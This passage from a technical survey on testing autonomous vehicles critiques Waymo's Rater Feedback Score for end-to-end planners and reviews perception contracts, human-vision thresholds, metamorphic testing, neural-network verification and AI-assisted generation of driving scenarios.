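The average is 6.58, unless another reference gives a higher score. Scores fall steeply outside the region. If the reference is rated 10, a plan that exceeds the region's limits by 40% at both times scores only 4, the minimum.

Descriptions of the formula differ in ways that can change a plan's score. Waymo's challenge page and *NTR* (2026), which presents a planner tested on the dataset, use the reference closest to the plan instead of the one that gives the highest score. If a plan lies inside the trust regions of two references, and the closer one is rated 5 and the other 10, the plan scores 5 using the closest reference and 10 using the highest-scoring one. The challenge page also doesn't specify whether the floor applies before or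 after averaging. Applying it before would raise the 3.16 in the example to 4 and the average to 7.0. According to *SimWAM* (2026), which describes another planner, the floor applies after averaging, and only when no single reference's trust region contains the plan at both times.

### From scores to accepted and rejected sets

A developer still has to turn the scores into verdicts. With 6 as the cut-off, A(s) could contain every plan that stays, at both times, inside the trust region of one reference rated 6 or higher. R(s) could contain every plan that does the same for a reference rated below 6. Plans that meet neither condition, or both, would be undecided. Although the plan in the example averages above 6, it would go to a reviewer because at 3 seconds it is 1.4 m beyond anything the raters approved.

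RFS has no undecided result, so a plan far from the references gets the floor score of 4. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the references either keep to the lane or change lanes. The planner went between them at high speed, where raters had scored nothing, and received a 4. In another scene, all three references turned left and the planner turned right, which also earned a 4. The right turn was clearly a mistake, but the 4 in the first scene only means that the plan was far from the references. Under *SimWAM*'s description, a plan that follows a reference rated 2 scores 2, which is lower than the score for a plan that no rater has examined.

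Errors in both directions are easy to construct with the double-parked van from earlier. Suppose the car approaches at 5 m/s and the best reference, rated 10, stops 4 m behind the van. A more cautious plan that stops 14 m behind the van is far outside the trust region and gets a 4 unless another reference is close, which is a false rejection if a 4 counts as a fail. A plan that is 2.5 m ahead of the reference at 3 seconds and 4.5 m ahead at 5 seconds ends half a metre into the back of the van, but it is inside both rectangles and gets a 10, which is a false acceptance under either method.

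The false acceptance occurs because the size of a trust region depends only on speed and time, and not on the van's position, which the raters know. A simple remedy is to combine the ratings with rules, so that a plan must be inside an accepted trust region and also pass a collision check wherever obstacle positions are known.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, point out two more loopholes. The formula checks only two instants, so a plan may swerve at 2 seconds and still get full marks if it is back in place at 3 seconds. Because only the highest score counts, a planner can also learn to aim for whichever highly rated reference is easiest to match. In training, but not in evaluation, they checked positions at every second from 1 to 5 and replaced the maximum with an average weighted towards the higher-rated references.

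Even with a perfect formula, WOD-E2E would evaluate only one plan per segment, because it is an open-loop test. Xu and colleagues attribute the open-loop design to the resources needed to simulate realistic camera images.

### Does a high score mean good driving?

Before RFS, researchers often scored planners by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the plan and the recorded drive. This penalises a planner for passing the van when the recorded driver waited. Xu and colleagues plotted RFS against ADE for 19 leaderboard entries and found only a mild tendency for planners with smaller errors to score higher. WayNet had one of the smallest errors and one of the lower scores, while HMVLM had a larger error and ranked near the top. However, Waymo measures the leaderboard's ADE from the highest-rated reference, not the recorded drive, so the plot doesn't quite test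 the older practice.

More recent results show closer agreement. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, list ten planners on the hidden test:

| Planner | RFS | ADE over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 2.682 m |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 2.662 m |
| RAP | 8.043 | 2.646 m |
| NTR | 7.998 | 2.755 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.742 m |
| IRL-VLA | 7.890 | 2.824 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.565 m |
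| DrivoR | 7.783 | 2.956 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.958 m |
| DrivePI | 7.516 | 2.907 m |

The five planners with the highest scores also have the smallest errors. FROST-Drive is the exception, with the largest error but a better score than three other planners. For ranking strong planners, the ratings therefore add less to a simple distance measure than they appeared to in the 2025 plot. They may still matter a good deal in individual scenes.

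Waymo defends the score more directly in the supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026). Its researchers made a simulated car follow each rated trajectory while the other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress and road departures. The trajectory that did best in the simulator also had the best RFS in 82% of cases and the best ADE in 51%. This supports the raters' judgement, since a rated trajectory's RFS is essentially its own rating. The experiment doesn't test the trust regions or the floor, which determine the score of every plan that raters haven't seen. Waymo also argues that fixed rules misjudge rare situations, for example when a car has to leave the road to avoid a crash, so the simulator's metrics may be wrong in some of the remaining 18% of cases.

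The most critical evidence comes from *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which asked annotators a different question about 151 of the validation scenes: whether each plan added any unsafe behaviour compared with the recorded drive. The annotators found added unsafe behaviour in 65% of the plans from a reimplementation of Poutine and in 51% of those from RAP. Even among the tenth of plans with the highest RFS, 40% added unsafe behaviour.

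Those percentages overstate the danger, because the list of 32 threats includes poor-quality driving, which accounts for much of the total, and the annotators had instructions to mark anything that might plausibly become dangerous. Plans with a collision-related threat made up 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP. Even so, 40% is far too high for a group of plans that a developer would accept based on their scores.

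Sun and colleagues also argue that the scenes RFS identifies as hard depend on the planner. They listed the worst tenth of scenes for Poutine and for RAP, and measured overlap as the number of scenes on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 25% when they ranked scenes by RFS and 56% when they ranked them by ADE. It was 73% for scenes with added threats, which they take as evidence that their own labels are more reliable. Much of that gap comes from the length of the lists. Two random lists of a tenth of the scenes would overlap by about 5%, whereas random lists as long as the threat lists, at 65% and 51% of scenes, would overlap by about 40%. The comparison between RFS and ADE is fair because their lists are the same length, and RFS does look noisier. With only three references in a scene, a small change in a plan can move it from the full score to the floor score.

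### Training planners on the score

Once the validation ratings were public, developers could use the score to train planners as well as to test them. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) did this with *Poutine*, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it to predict trajectories, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations recorded by Waymo. They then had it generate eight trajectories for each of 479 rated validation frames, scored them with RFS, and adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. This raised its score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, and Poutine finished first in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

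Xu and colleagues take Poutine's success as evidence that training works best when the reward matches the test. They contrast Poutine with AutoVLA, which used ADE as its reward and scored 7.556. The two planners also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Poutine's own gain of 0.08 is better evidence, though the gain is small.

A planner may also improve its score by memorising the references. Lu and colleagues trained several planners on 338 rated sequences and set aside another 100. The table compares the planners' gains on those 100 with their gains on all 438, including the training sequences.

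| Planner | Gain on the 100 unseen sequences | Gain on all 438 |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL (Lu and colleagues' own) | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Curious-VLA | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| WAM-Flow | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| AutoVLA | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Curious-VLA improved by more than a point overall but barely improved on unseen sequences. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that it drove much better. DIAL's score on unseen sequences rose from 7.696 to 8.211, which is a large gain for this benchmark, but Lu and colleagues used those same 100 sequences to choose which version of the model to report, which probably inflates the result a little.

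Two of the best planners of 2026 also learned from the ratings. GGDriver generates 64 candidate trajectories and picks one with a scoring network trained to predict RFS. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) left the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged and trained a small controller on 120 rated frames. The controller sets how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its trajectory.

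### Can the score still tell planners apart?

Seo and Joa report 8.135 on the hidden test, just ahead of 8.110 for GGDriver and 8.079 for *DriveMA* (2026). The best published score has risen by about 0.15 since Poutine won the challenge. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open, and each team can submit up to six entries every 30 days.

For comparison, Rowe and colleagues calculated that the recorded drives score 8.13. Later papers describe this as the human level, although the logs mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's own software. Planners have not necessarily caught up with the recorded drives, because the 8.13 is for the validation scenes and planners tend to do worse on the hidden test. Poutine scored 8.12 on validation before its training on ratings and 7.91 on the test, and the planner in *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent*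 (2026) dropped from 7.96 to 7.74. Seo and Joa's controller scored 8.30 on the validation frames they had set aside and 8.135 on the test. The recorded drives may or may not score lower on the test too.

Real drives surprisingly lose almost two points out of ten. Raters may have found fault with the driving, or acceptable drives may have fallen outside every trust region. The average can't separate these two causes, but a developer could do so by having raters score the recorded drives directly.

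RFS can certainly separate a planner from a model that hasn't learned to drive. General-purpose Qwen models with no driving training scored 5.4 and 5.6 on validation. It is much less clear that RFS can rank the leading planners. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across scenes, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because Waymo weights the eleven scenario types equally, regardless of how many scenes each has. The errors partly cancel when two planners drive the same scenes, but a lead of 0.025 is still too small to mean much without error margins, which the published rankings don't include.

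Planners' scores differ more on the hand-picked Spotlight scenes. In *DriveMA*'s comparison, five planners score from 7.54 to 8.06 overall and from 6.41 to 7.25 on Spotlight. That subset is harder, but it is only one of the eleven types, so each planner's Spotlight average is based on fewer scenes.

Current scores also leave room for improvement. Lu and colleagues drew 128 trajectories per scene from a planner trained to vary its manoeuvres, and the highest-rated trajectory in each scene scored 9.14 on average. A planner on the road has no ratings to choose by, and picking the best of 128 also rewards lucky matches. Still, the result suggests that the candidates often included a better plan than the one the planner chose.

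For an envelope, the plans outside every trust region are a bigger problem than the order of the leaderboard. After training, 68.0% of DIAL's plans were inside a trust region, so the scheme above would leave nearly a third undecided. Developers can have raters score those plans and add them as new references, so the new ratings cover where the planner actually drives. They would need to repeat this whenever retraining changed the planner's behaviour, and keep some of the rated scenes out of training so that the next test still measures driving.

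## Setting the limits for a perception model

A perception model's output has a right answer in every scene, even when drivers may disagree about what to do, such as whether to pass a double-parked van. A tester who knows the true positions of objects can compare the model's object list with them. An envelope that accepted only exact matches would be useless, because no model places every object to the centimetre and many errors are harmless. Reporting a car as two metres too far away hardly matters if the car is parked on a side street, but the same error may cause a crash if the car is directly ahead. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) treats some errors as inevitable, given noisy images and networks of limited size, and tries to limit the high-risk ones.

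As with a camera-based planner, nobody can define the situations for a perception model in terms of pixels. Developers can work around this by calculating which errors the rest of the car can tolerate, measuring what people can still see, comparing the model's answers on related images, or training a second network to recognise the situation.

### Working back from the braking distance

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. If the planner and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond to a detection, the car covers another 7.5 m first. The perception model therefore has to report a pedestrian standing in the lane before the car comes within 30 m.

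Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible at 45 m, the model must detect them by 30 m, and the car covers the 15 m in between in one second. A model that processes ten images a second can then miss the pedestrian in at most ten images in a row, which leaves no margin. So the envelope has to set limits on sequences of outputs. A single miss at 40 m is harmless if a detection follows soon enough, but a tester can't tell from that one image whether one will follow.

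The same calculation gives a limit for errors in distance. If the planner brakes when the reported distance falls to 35 m, the limit for overstating the distance is 5 m. Understating it makes the car brake too early, which is unpleasant for the passengers but doesn't endanger the pedestrian, so that limit can be looser.

Sometimes no perception model is good enough. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 52.5 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who becomes visible at 45 m. The planner would have to keep the speed below about 13.8 m/s wherever a pedestrian could appear at that distance.

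Researchers call limits of this kind a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a set of allowed outputs M(x) for each true state x of the system, with two conditions:

- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in M(x), the system stays within a chosen set of safe states.
- Conformance: the perception model's output is always in M(x), in every environment the contract covers.

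M(x) is the accepted set of an envelope. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of the vehicle. Conformance depends on the network and on the weather, so in practice they check it on samples.

### Which misreadings an aircraft can tolerate

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked out the accepted sets for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

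Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance and the angle into three ranges each, which gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each estimate by going straight, turning left or turning right. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is right. Then they assumed the network could return any estimate, and a program searched backwards from the unsafe states for the estimates that led there, without using any images or the network itself.

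The table shows the result for three of the nine states. The percentages in the last two columns follow from misreading rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on 11,108 images, if errors in distance and angle are independent, as their probability model assumes.

| True state of the aircraft | Accepted estimates | Rejected estimates | TaxiNet exactly right | TaxiNet within the accepted set |
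|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the line, pointing straight ahead | 9 | none | 65% | 100% |
| 2.7 to 8 m to the right, pointing straight ahead | 6 | 3 that cause a right turn | 41% | 88% |
| 2.7 to 8 m to the right, pointing at least 12° to the right | 3 | 6 that cause a right turn or no turn | 31% | 74% |

In the last state the aircraft has to turn left, and three estimates make it do so. One of them places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway, which is wrong but harmless as long as the network estimates the heading correctly. A test that required exact estimates would fail TaxiNet 69% of the time in this state, and more than 60% of those failures would be false rejections. The errors that matter occur 26% of the time, which is a high rate, although a grid of nine states is too coarse to predict how a real aircraft would move. The method also works on finer grids, and the program needed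 about 82 seconds for one with 303 possible estimates.

The accepted sets are only as good as the safety limits they are based on. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. The middle range in the table extends 2.7 m to each side, so an envelope built on it would accept estimates that let the aircraft stray beyond 1.5 m. A mistake in the vehicle model has the same effect. If the brakes in the earlier example achieve only 4 m/s², a detection at 31 m passes, but the car hits the pedestrian.

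Păsăreanu and colleagues also turned their analysis into a monitor that stops the aircraft when a sequence of estimates could lead to an unsafe outcome. The true position is unknown during operation, so the monitor has to rely on the estimates alone and reject every sequence that might end unsafely, including some that would have ended safely. In their calculations, the chance that the monitor had intervened approached 100% as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of TaxiNet.

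### When the model breaks its contract

A perception model that is right 99% of the time still violates a contract that requires 100% accuracy. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers then can't tell from the contract how safe the system is. Their method instead calculates a probability of failure, using a separate table of error rates for the perception model TaxiNet in each lighting condition. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which overstates its accuracy in dark images and understates it in bright ones.

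Watson and colleagues combine each table with a model of the controller and the aircraft. For a bright stretch of taxiway followed by a dark one, they add the probability of failing on the bright stretch to the probability of completing it safely and then failing on the dark one. The second probability depends on the aircraft's position as it enters the dark stretch, since an off-centre aircraft has less room for error. If most of the risk comes from the dark stretch, developers can retrain the network on dark images or remove night operation from the ODD.

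Miao and colleagues applied contracts to driving in the CARLA simulator. Their car used two networks, YOLO v8n to find the car in front and LaneNet to find the lane, and an RSS formula to decide when to brake hard. They tested 54 combinations of road shape, weather and steering controller. All 54 drives were safe when the car used true positions from the simulator. When it used the networks, only the nine drives in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose extreme fog and rain, so these results don't estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving. They do show that a sound braking rule helps little when the distances it receives are wrong.

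They then used the contract in reverse, training another network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs to propose, for any output, a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe and increased driving time by an average of only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the proposed set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof that the corrected car is safe requires 100%.

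Other work depends on the same condition. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) landed a small drone safely using a learned set that contains the true value "with high probability"; the same task failed without the set. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports 100% safety for a model race car with a laser scanner, compared with 93% for an earlier method, but its guarantee holds only if the bound on the perception error is valid. A developer who checks that bound only in good weather could accept a model that fails in fog.

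### Limits from human eyesight

Contracts need a mathematical model of the controller, which developers may not have when they buy or train a perception model separately. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets limits without a controller model. If people still recognise an object after a change to the image, the perception model has to recognise it too.

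To find out how much change people tolerate, Hu and colleagues altered photographs in eight ways, at many strengths, and showed them, along with the unaltered originals, to about 2,000 participants online. Each photograph appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". The experiment collected five answers for each image, 80,000 in total.

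They measured the strength of every alteration as 1 minus VIF, an established measure of how much visual information an altered image retains. This scale runs from 0 (no visible loss of quality) towards 1 (almost no information left). They then looked for the points at which people did significantly worse, with one threshold where accuracy drops and another where people start to change their answers.

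| Alteration | Accuracy drops at | Answers change at |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives slightly different values for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86. The two contrast thresholds are far apart, which can happen if people start getting some images wrong and about as many others right.

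A model meets the first requirement if it is at least as accurate on images altered up to the threshold as it is on the originals. None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but not all of them lost much accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, scored 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% with noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. To pass, a model's drop plus a margin for sampling error had to be zero or less, and the margin alone was 1.0 point. Even a model that lost no accuracy would therefore have failed, and ResNet50 would have needed more than 100% on the noisy images. Other failures were much clearer. RLAT, tested on the small, blurry pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast.

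The requirement can accept a bad model, because it only compares the model's accuracy before and after the pictures are altered. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 recognises a third of the pictures before the change in brightness and a third after it, so it passes. Developers also need to set a minimum accuracy on the unaltered pictures. The thresholds may also be too lenient for driving, since a driver can look at the road for longer than 0.2 seconds, and a car with a laser scanner can detect a pedestrian in the dark that no person would see.

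False rejections occur because the limits don't account for what the vehicle does with the information. Missing a distant parked car in a frosted picture counts as much as missing the car in front. An alteration below the threshold can also hide a car completely in a few pictures, since the thresholds are based on people's average performance.

The limits don't transfer to other cameras either. For frost, accuracy dropped at 0.84 on the ordinary photographs but at 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own images, and with pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. This would not take long, because each type of alteration needs 5,000 glances of 0.2 seconds, or 1,000 seconds of viewing.

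### Comparing a model's answers with each other

If people tend to give the same answer before and after a change to an image, a tester can check whether the model's answer also stays the same, without knowing the right answer. This check uses a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output must or must not change when the tester changes the input in a known way.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, created a language called NOMOS for writing such relations. The k is the number of times a test has to run the model. They tested no driving models, but a relation for a pedestrian detector could look like this:

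```
input x1;
var x2 := mirror(x1);
output n1;
output n2;
{
  n1 = countPedestrians(x1)
  n2 = countPedestrians(x2)
}
ensures n1==n2;
```

The first two lines take an image and make a mirrored copy. The code in braces runs the detector on both, and the last line requires it to find the same number of pedestrians in each. NOMOS turns the text into a program that tries thousands of images and lists those that break the rule. The user has to supply functions such as "mirror".

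A test can require a model to give the same answer when an image is mirrored. This relation holds for detecting whether a pedestrian is present, because a mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian. But a mirrored "keep right" arrow means "keep left", so a model that reads both signs correctly gives two different answers and fails the test. The mistake is in the relation, which should require the opposite direction for the mirrored sign.

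Mistakes of this kind are harder to notice when the change is gradual. A little frost on the camera shouldn't alter the number of pedestrians the model finds, but enough frost hides them, and then even a perfect detector breaks the relation. NOMOS has a "requires" statement for such conditions, and the thresholds of Hu and colleagues could supply the number:

```
requires visualChange(x1, x2) <= 0.91;
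```

The value of 0.91 was measured for cars, so a pedestrian detector would need its own value. The artificial frost also has to resemble real frost closely enough for the test to be valid.

Another solution is to make the relation work in one direction only. Christakis and colleagues required that if a model reads a blurred handwritten digit correctly, it must also read the sharp original correctly. The blurred digit need not be legible. Their model, which was 97% accurate, broke the rule in about 22 of 5,000 tests.

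In total they wrote 30 relations for models with tasks such as assessing credit applications, recognising spoken commands and landing a simulated spacecraft, and found violations of 24. The other six show how a bad model can pass a metamorphic test. Four of them held because the input they concerned, such as an applicant's instalment rate, had almost no influence on the model's output. Similarly, a detector that never finds any pedestrians always passes the mirror test. Metamorphic relations therefore work best alongside tests with known answers, where they extend a small set of labelled images to many unlabelled ones.

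Each test needs at least two runs of the model, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LAZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips runs whose result can't affect the verdict. For instance, once a model has classified the sharp digit correctly, the blur relation holds whatever the model outputs for the blurred one. LAZ found the same number of violations as NOMOS and increased the number of tests per second by a median of 33%. Developers can also ask language models to draft relations, but a draft may contain the same mistake as the mirrored sign.

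### Learning to recognise the situation

Some requirements apply only in certain situations. For example, a network that steers by camera should never suggest a sharp left when the road bends sharply to the right. To prove this the way Katz and colleagues proved properties of ACAS Xu, an engineer would have to write "the road bends sharply to the right" as limits on pixel values.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, replaced those limits with a trained recogniser. They studied an Audi network, a backup for the main system, that takes a camera image and computes the car's next waypoint and its orientation there. People labelled a set of images by whether the road bends to the right. The recogniser, a small second network, then learned to reproduce the labels from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers, where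 a few numbers summarise the whole image.

The proof needs only the part of the network after that layer. A solver looks for values in the layer that make the recogniser identify a right bend and the Audi network steer left. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every image the recogniser identifies as a right bend. To exclude values that no real road would produce, Cheng and colleagues limited the search to the range they had recorded on training images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. During operation, a monitor must warn whenever a value leaves that range, because the proof no longer applies.

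With this method they proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left on a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect a flaw in the network. A proof can also fail because the solver finds a combination of values that lies within the recorded range but that no image produces. Cheng and colleagues reduced such false rejections by also recording the differences between neighbouring values, which narrows the range.

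For some situations they couldn't train a useful recogniser. The one for traffic in the adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. They think this is because a network discards whatever it doesn't need for its output, so its last layers held little information about the neighbouring cars. If the waypoints should take those cars into account, the failure suggests a problem with the Audi network as well as a limit of the method.

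Even a good recogniser makes mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues give each combination a probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser reports a right bend | α | β |
| Recogniser reports no right bend | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

Images in the β group can cause false rejections. If the recogniser mistakes a left bend for a right one, the solver may flag steering left as unsafe even though it is correct. Images in the γ group can cause false acceptances, because the proof leaves out right bends that the recogniser missed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof is valid with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaved safely on all the images used to train the recogniser.

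That figure is misleading for rare situations, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose one image in a thousand shows debris on the road, and the recogniser never reports any. Then γ is 0.001 and the guarantee appears to be 99.9%, although the proof covers no images of debris. The share of debris images that the recogniser misses, γ / (α + γ), is a more accurate measure, and in this example it is 100%. To measure it, developers need many labelled images of debris, and at this rate they would have to look through about a million ordinary images to find a thousand.

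## Generating test situations with AI tools

Finding enough examples of a rare situation by hand is slow. AI tools can speed up the search or create the missing situations. But they produce scenarios far faster than people can check them, and some are useless as tests. For example, a simulated truck may change direction instantly, or a scenario may end in a crash that no driver could have avoided.

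### Picking rare clips out of driving logs

Situations taken from recorded drives have the advantage that they really happened. Waymo searched its logs mostly by existing labels, whereas *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the front-camera images. It cut logs from the self-driving company Motional into 30-second clips, and the model labeled each clip with a type, such as roadwork, and scored its difficulty from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail situations. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips.

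Unlike a search by labels, this method can find an object that the car's perception software failed to label. But the model received only front-camera footage, so it could miss a cyclist coming up alongside. A clip also qualified only if the unusual event changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This excluded clips in which the car drove past a hazard without reacting, although those could be the most useful for testing perception.

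The 81.72% covers only the clips that the model passed on to the experts. At that rate, experts would have to review about 24,500 clips to confirm 20,000. If the logs held a million clips and 1% of the remaining 975,500 were also long-tail situations, the model would have missed nearly 10,000, or about a third of all the long-tail clips. Developers can estimate how many the model missed by having people review a random sample of the low-scoring clips.

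### Rebuilding scenes from dashcam film

Private dashcams film almost everywhere, not just in the handful of cities where test fleets drive. Recorded video can't react to a planner, so a closed-loop test requires a simulation of the filmed scene. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) started with 4,375 dashcam videos of work zones and rebuilt 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities.

A single camera doesn't show scale, because a small object nearby looks the same as a large one further away. Dash2Sim gets the scale by finding Google Street View images of the same street, matching them with frames of the video, and using their known locations to work out the car's path in metres. Other software detects vehicles, cones and barriers, estimates their positions in three dimensions, and places them on roads from OpenStreetMap, a public map. On driving data with accurate reference positions,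 the median error in the path was within 10 cm, but the whole scene could still be 3 to 9 m out of place on the map, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

To catch such errors, Ghosh and colleagues replayed each driver's path in the simulator as if a planner had chosen it. The drivers in the videos had all got through the work zone without incident, so their driving should have scored well. If the simulator reported a collision or a car off the road, the reconstruction was probably wrong. Of the 4,244 scenes, 2,201 (52%) scored above 90 out of 100 and passed.

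The check needs no manual labelling, but it probably discards good scenes along with bad ones. Recorded human drives score only 85 on a set of hard situations from the simulator's own data, so a threshold of 90 excludes some real driving. It may be most likely to exclude scenes in which the driver had to do something unusual, such as crossing a double yellow line, and these scenes are the most needed in a long-tail dataset.

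All five planners that Ghosh and colleagues tested on the verified scenes did poorly. The best, which combines a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism, scored 57.5, and the purely learned ones scored between 17.7 and 32.7. The planners received the reconstructed positions of all objects, so these results don't measure perception.

To test a planner that takes camera images directly, the simulator must also draw what the cameras would see from places where the dashcam never was. One approach, Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a filmed scene out of soft coloured blobs and renders them from a new angle. Another uses generative video models, which are called world models if they predict the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. A world model could show a planner situations that nobody has filmed. But the tester also needs to know where the objects are, since it's hard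 to tell from video alone whether the car touched a cyclist or missed by 10 cm. Ghosh and colleagues point out that both approaches depend on detailed inputs, which mostly come from fleets with expensive sensors.

When OmniRe, a splatting method, used depth estimates from Dash2Sim, its rendered images improved by up to 19% on measures of how realistic they look to people, but by only 0.9% on a measure that compares pixels. Neither figure shows that a perception model would respond to the rendered images as it does to real ones. Developers can check that more directly by running the model on a real recording and on a rendered copy of the same drive, then comparing the object lists it produces.

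### Following a request through PlannerForge

Logs and dashcam film contain only what somebody happened to record. If a tester wants a particular situation, a language model can help to build it. Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PlannerForge*, connected the whole process from a typed request to a planner's test result. One of their examples is a request for a Munich intersection with light traffic and a focus on a turning truck. It goes through these steps:

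1. A language model turns the request into a form with fixed entries for the location, the types of road, the density of traffic, the mix of vehicles and the duration.
2. Ordinary software downloads the roads from OpenStreetMap. The traffic simulator SUMO fills them with vehicles that follow each other and change lanes according to set rules.
3. The user picks the car that the planner will drive and the place it has to reach. The language model can suggest a car.
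4. The scenario joins a database. The language model retrieves scenarios from it by location, descriptive tags, road layout, other road users and speed.
5. The user asks for changes, such as a different route for one vehicle or a more aggressive driver in another. The language model edits SUMO's files, and SUMO simulates the traffic again.
6. The planner drives the chosen car, while the software records its trajectory and any collision.

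The form in step 1 has no entry for turning, so the original request can only add trucks to the traffic. A truck turns only by chance or because the user changes its route in step 5. The language model never writes roads or trajectories, so it cannot invent a street or make a car jump sideways.

Gao and colleagues sent 200 requests through the chain, once with a commercial model (Qwen3.6-plus) and once with an open one (Qwen3.6:35b) that runs on a single graphics card.

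| Requests remaining after | Commercial model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the scenario | 192 | 192 |
| Retrieving it from the database | 181 | 170 |
| Editing it | 165 (83%) | 156 (78%) |
| Running the planner | 165 (83%) | 156 (78%) |

Each scenario took about two minutes. Many of the retrieval losses happened because the language model added plausible tags that nobody had asked for. It invented the tag "traffic jam" 139 times, although no scenario in the database has that tag. In editing, the model had usually made the requested change, but SUMO couldn't run the result or convert it back.

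In a separate comparison, PlannerForge produced a scenario that ran in the planner for 193 of 200 requests, against 144 for Scenario Factory 2.0, an earlier rule-based tool. Scenario Factory 2.0 can't read requests and received only the city name, so none of its 56 failures came from misunderstanding a request. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well PlannerForge's language model understands requests. A better measure is the share of requested cities, roads and vehicles that PlannerForge delivered, which was 92 to 96%.

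The difference in editing was larger. Depending on the type of edit, 94.8% to 100% of PlannerForge's edits were physically valid, compared with 31% for *From Words to Collisions*, an earlier tool from the same research group in which a language model wrote the vehicles' coordinates directly. The improvement comes mainly from having SUMO compute the motion, so it isn't evidence that newer language models are better at physics.

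Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the other vehicles follow fixed trajectories and don't react to the tested car. If its planner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it, and the log will include a collision that a real driver would have prevented.

Other tools start from documents instead of requests. Gao and colleagues mention TARGET, which translates traffic rules into scenarios, and SoVAR and LeGEND, which rebuild crashes from accident reports. Crash reports are a promising source because each describes a situation that a driver has already failed to handle. But a report may leave out exact speeds and distances, and if the tool has to estimate them, the simulated crash may be much easier or harder to avoid than the real one.

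### Reaching every case of a rule

A rule about overtaking cyclists is tested only when the car overtakes a cyclist. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios from traffic rules written in a temporal logic similar to the one used in the earlier rule for following distance. Each rule has a precondition, which describes when it applies, and a postcondition, which describes what the car must then do. STADA looks for all the different ways the precondition can become true.

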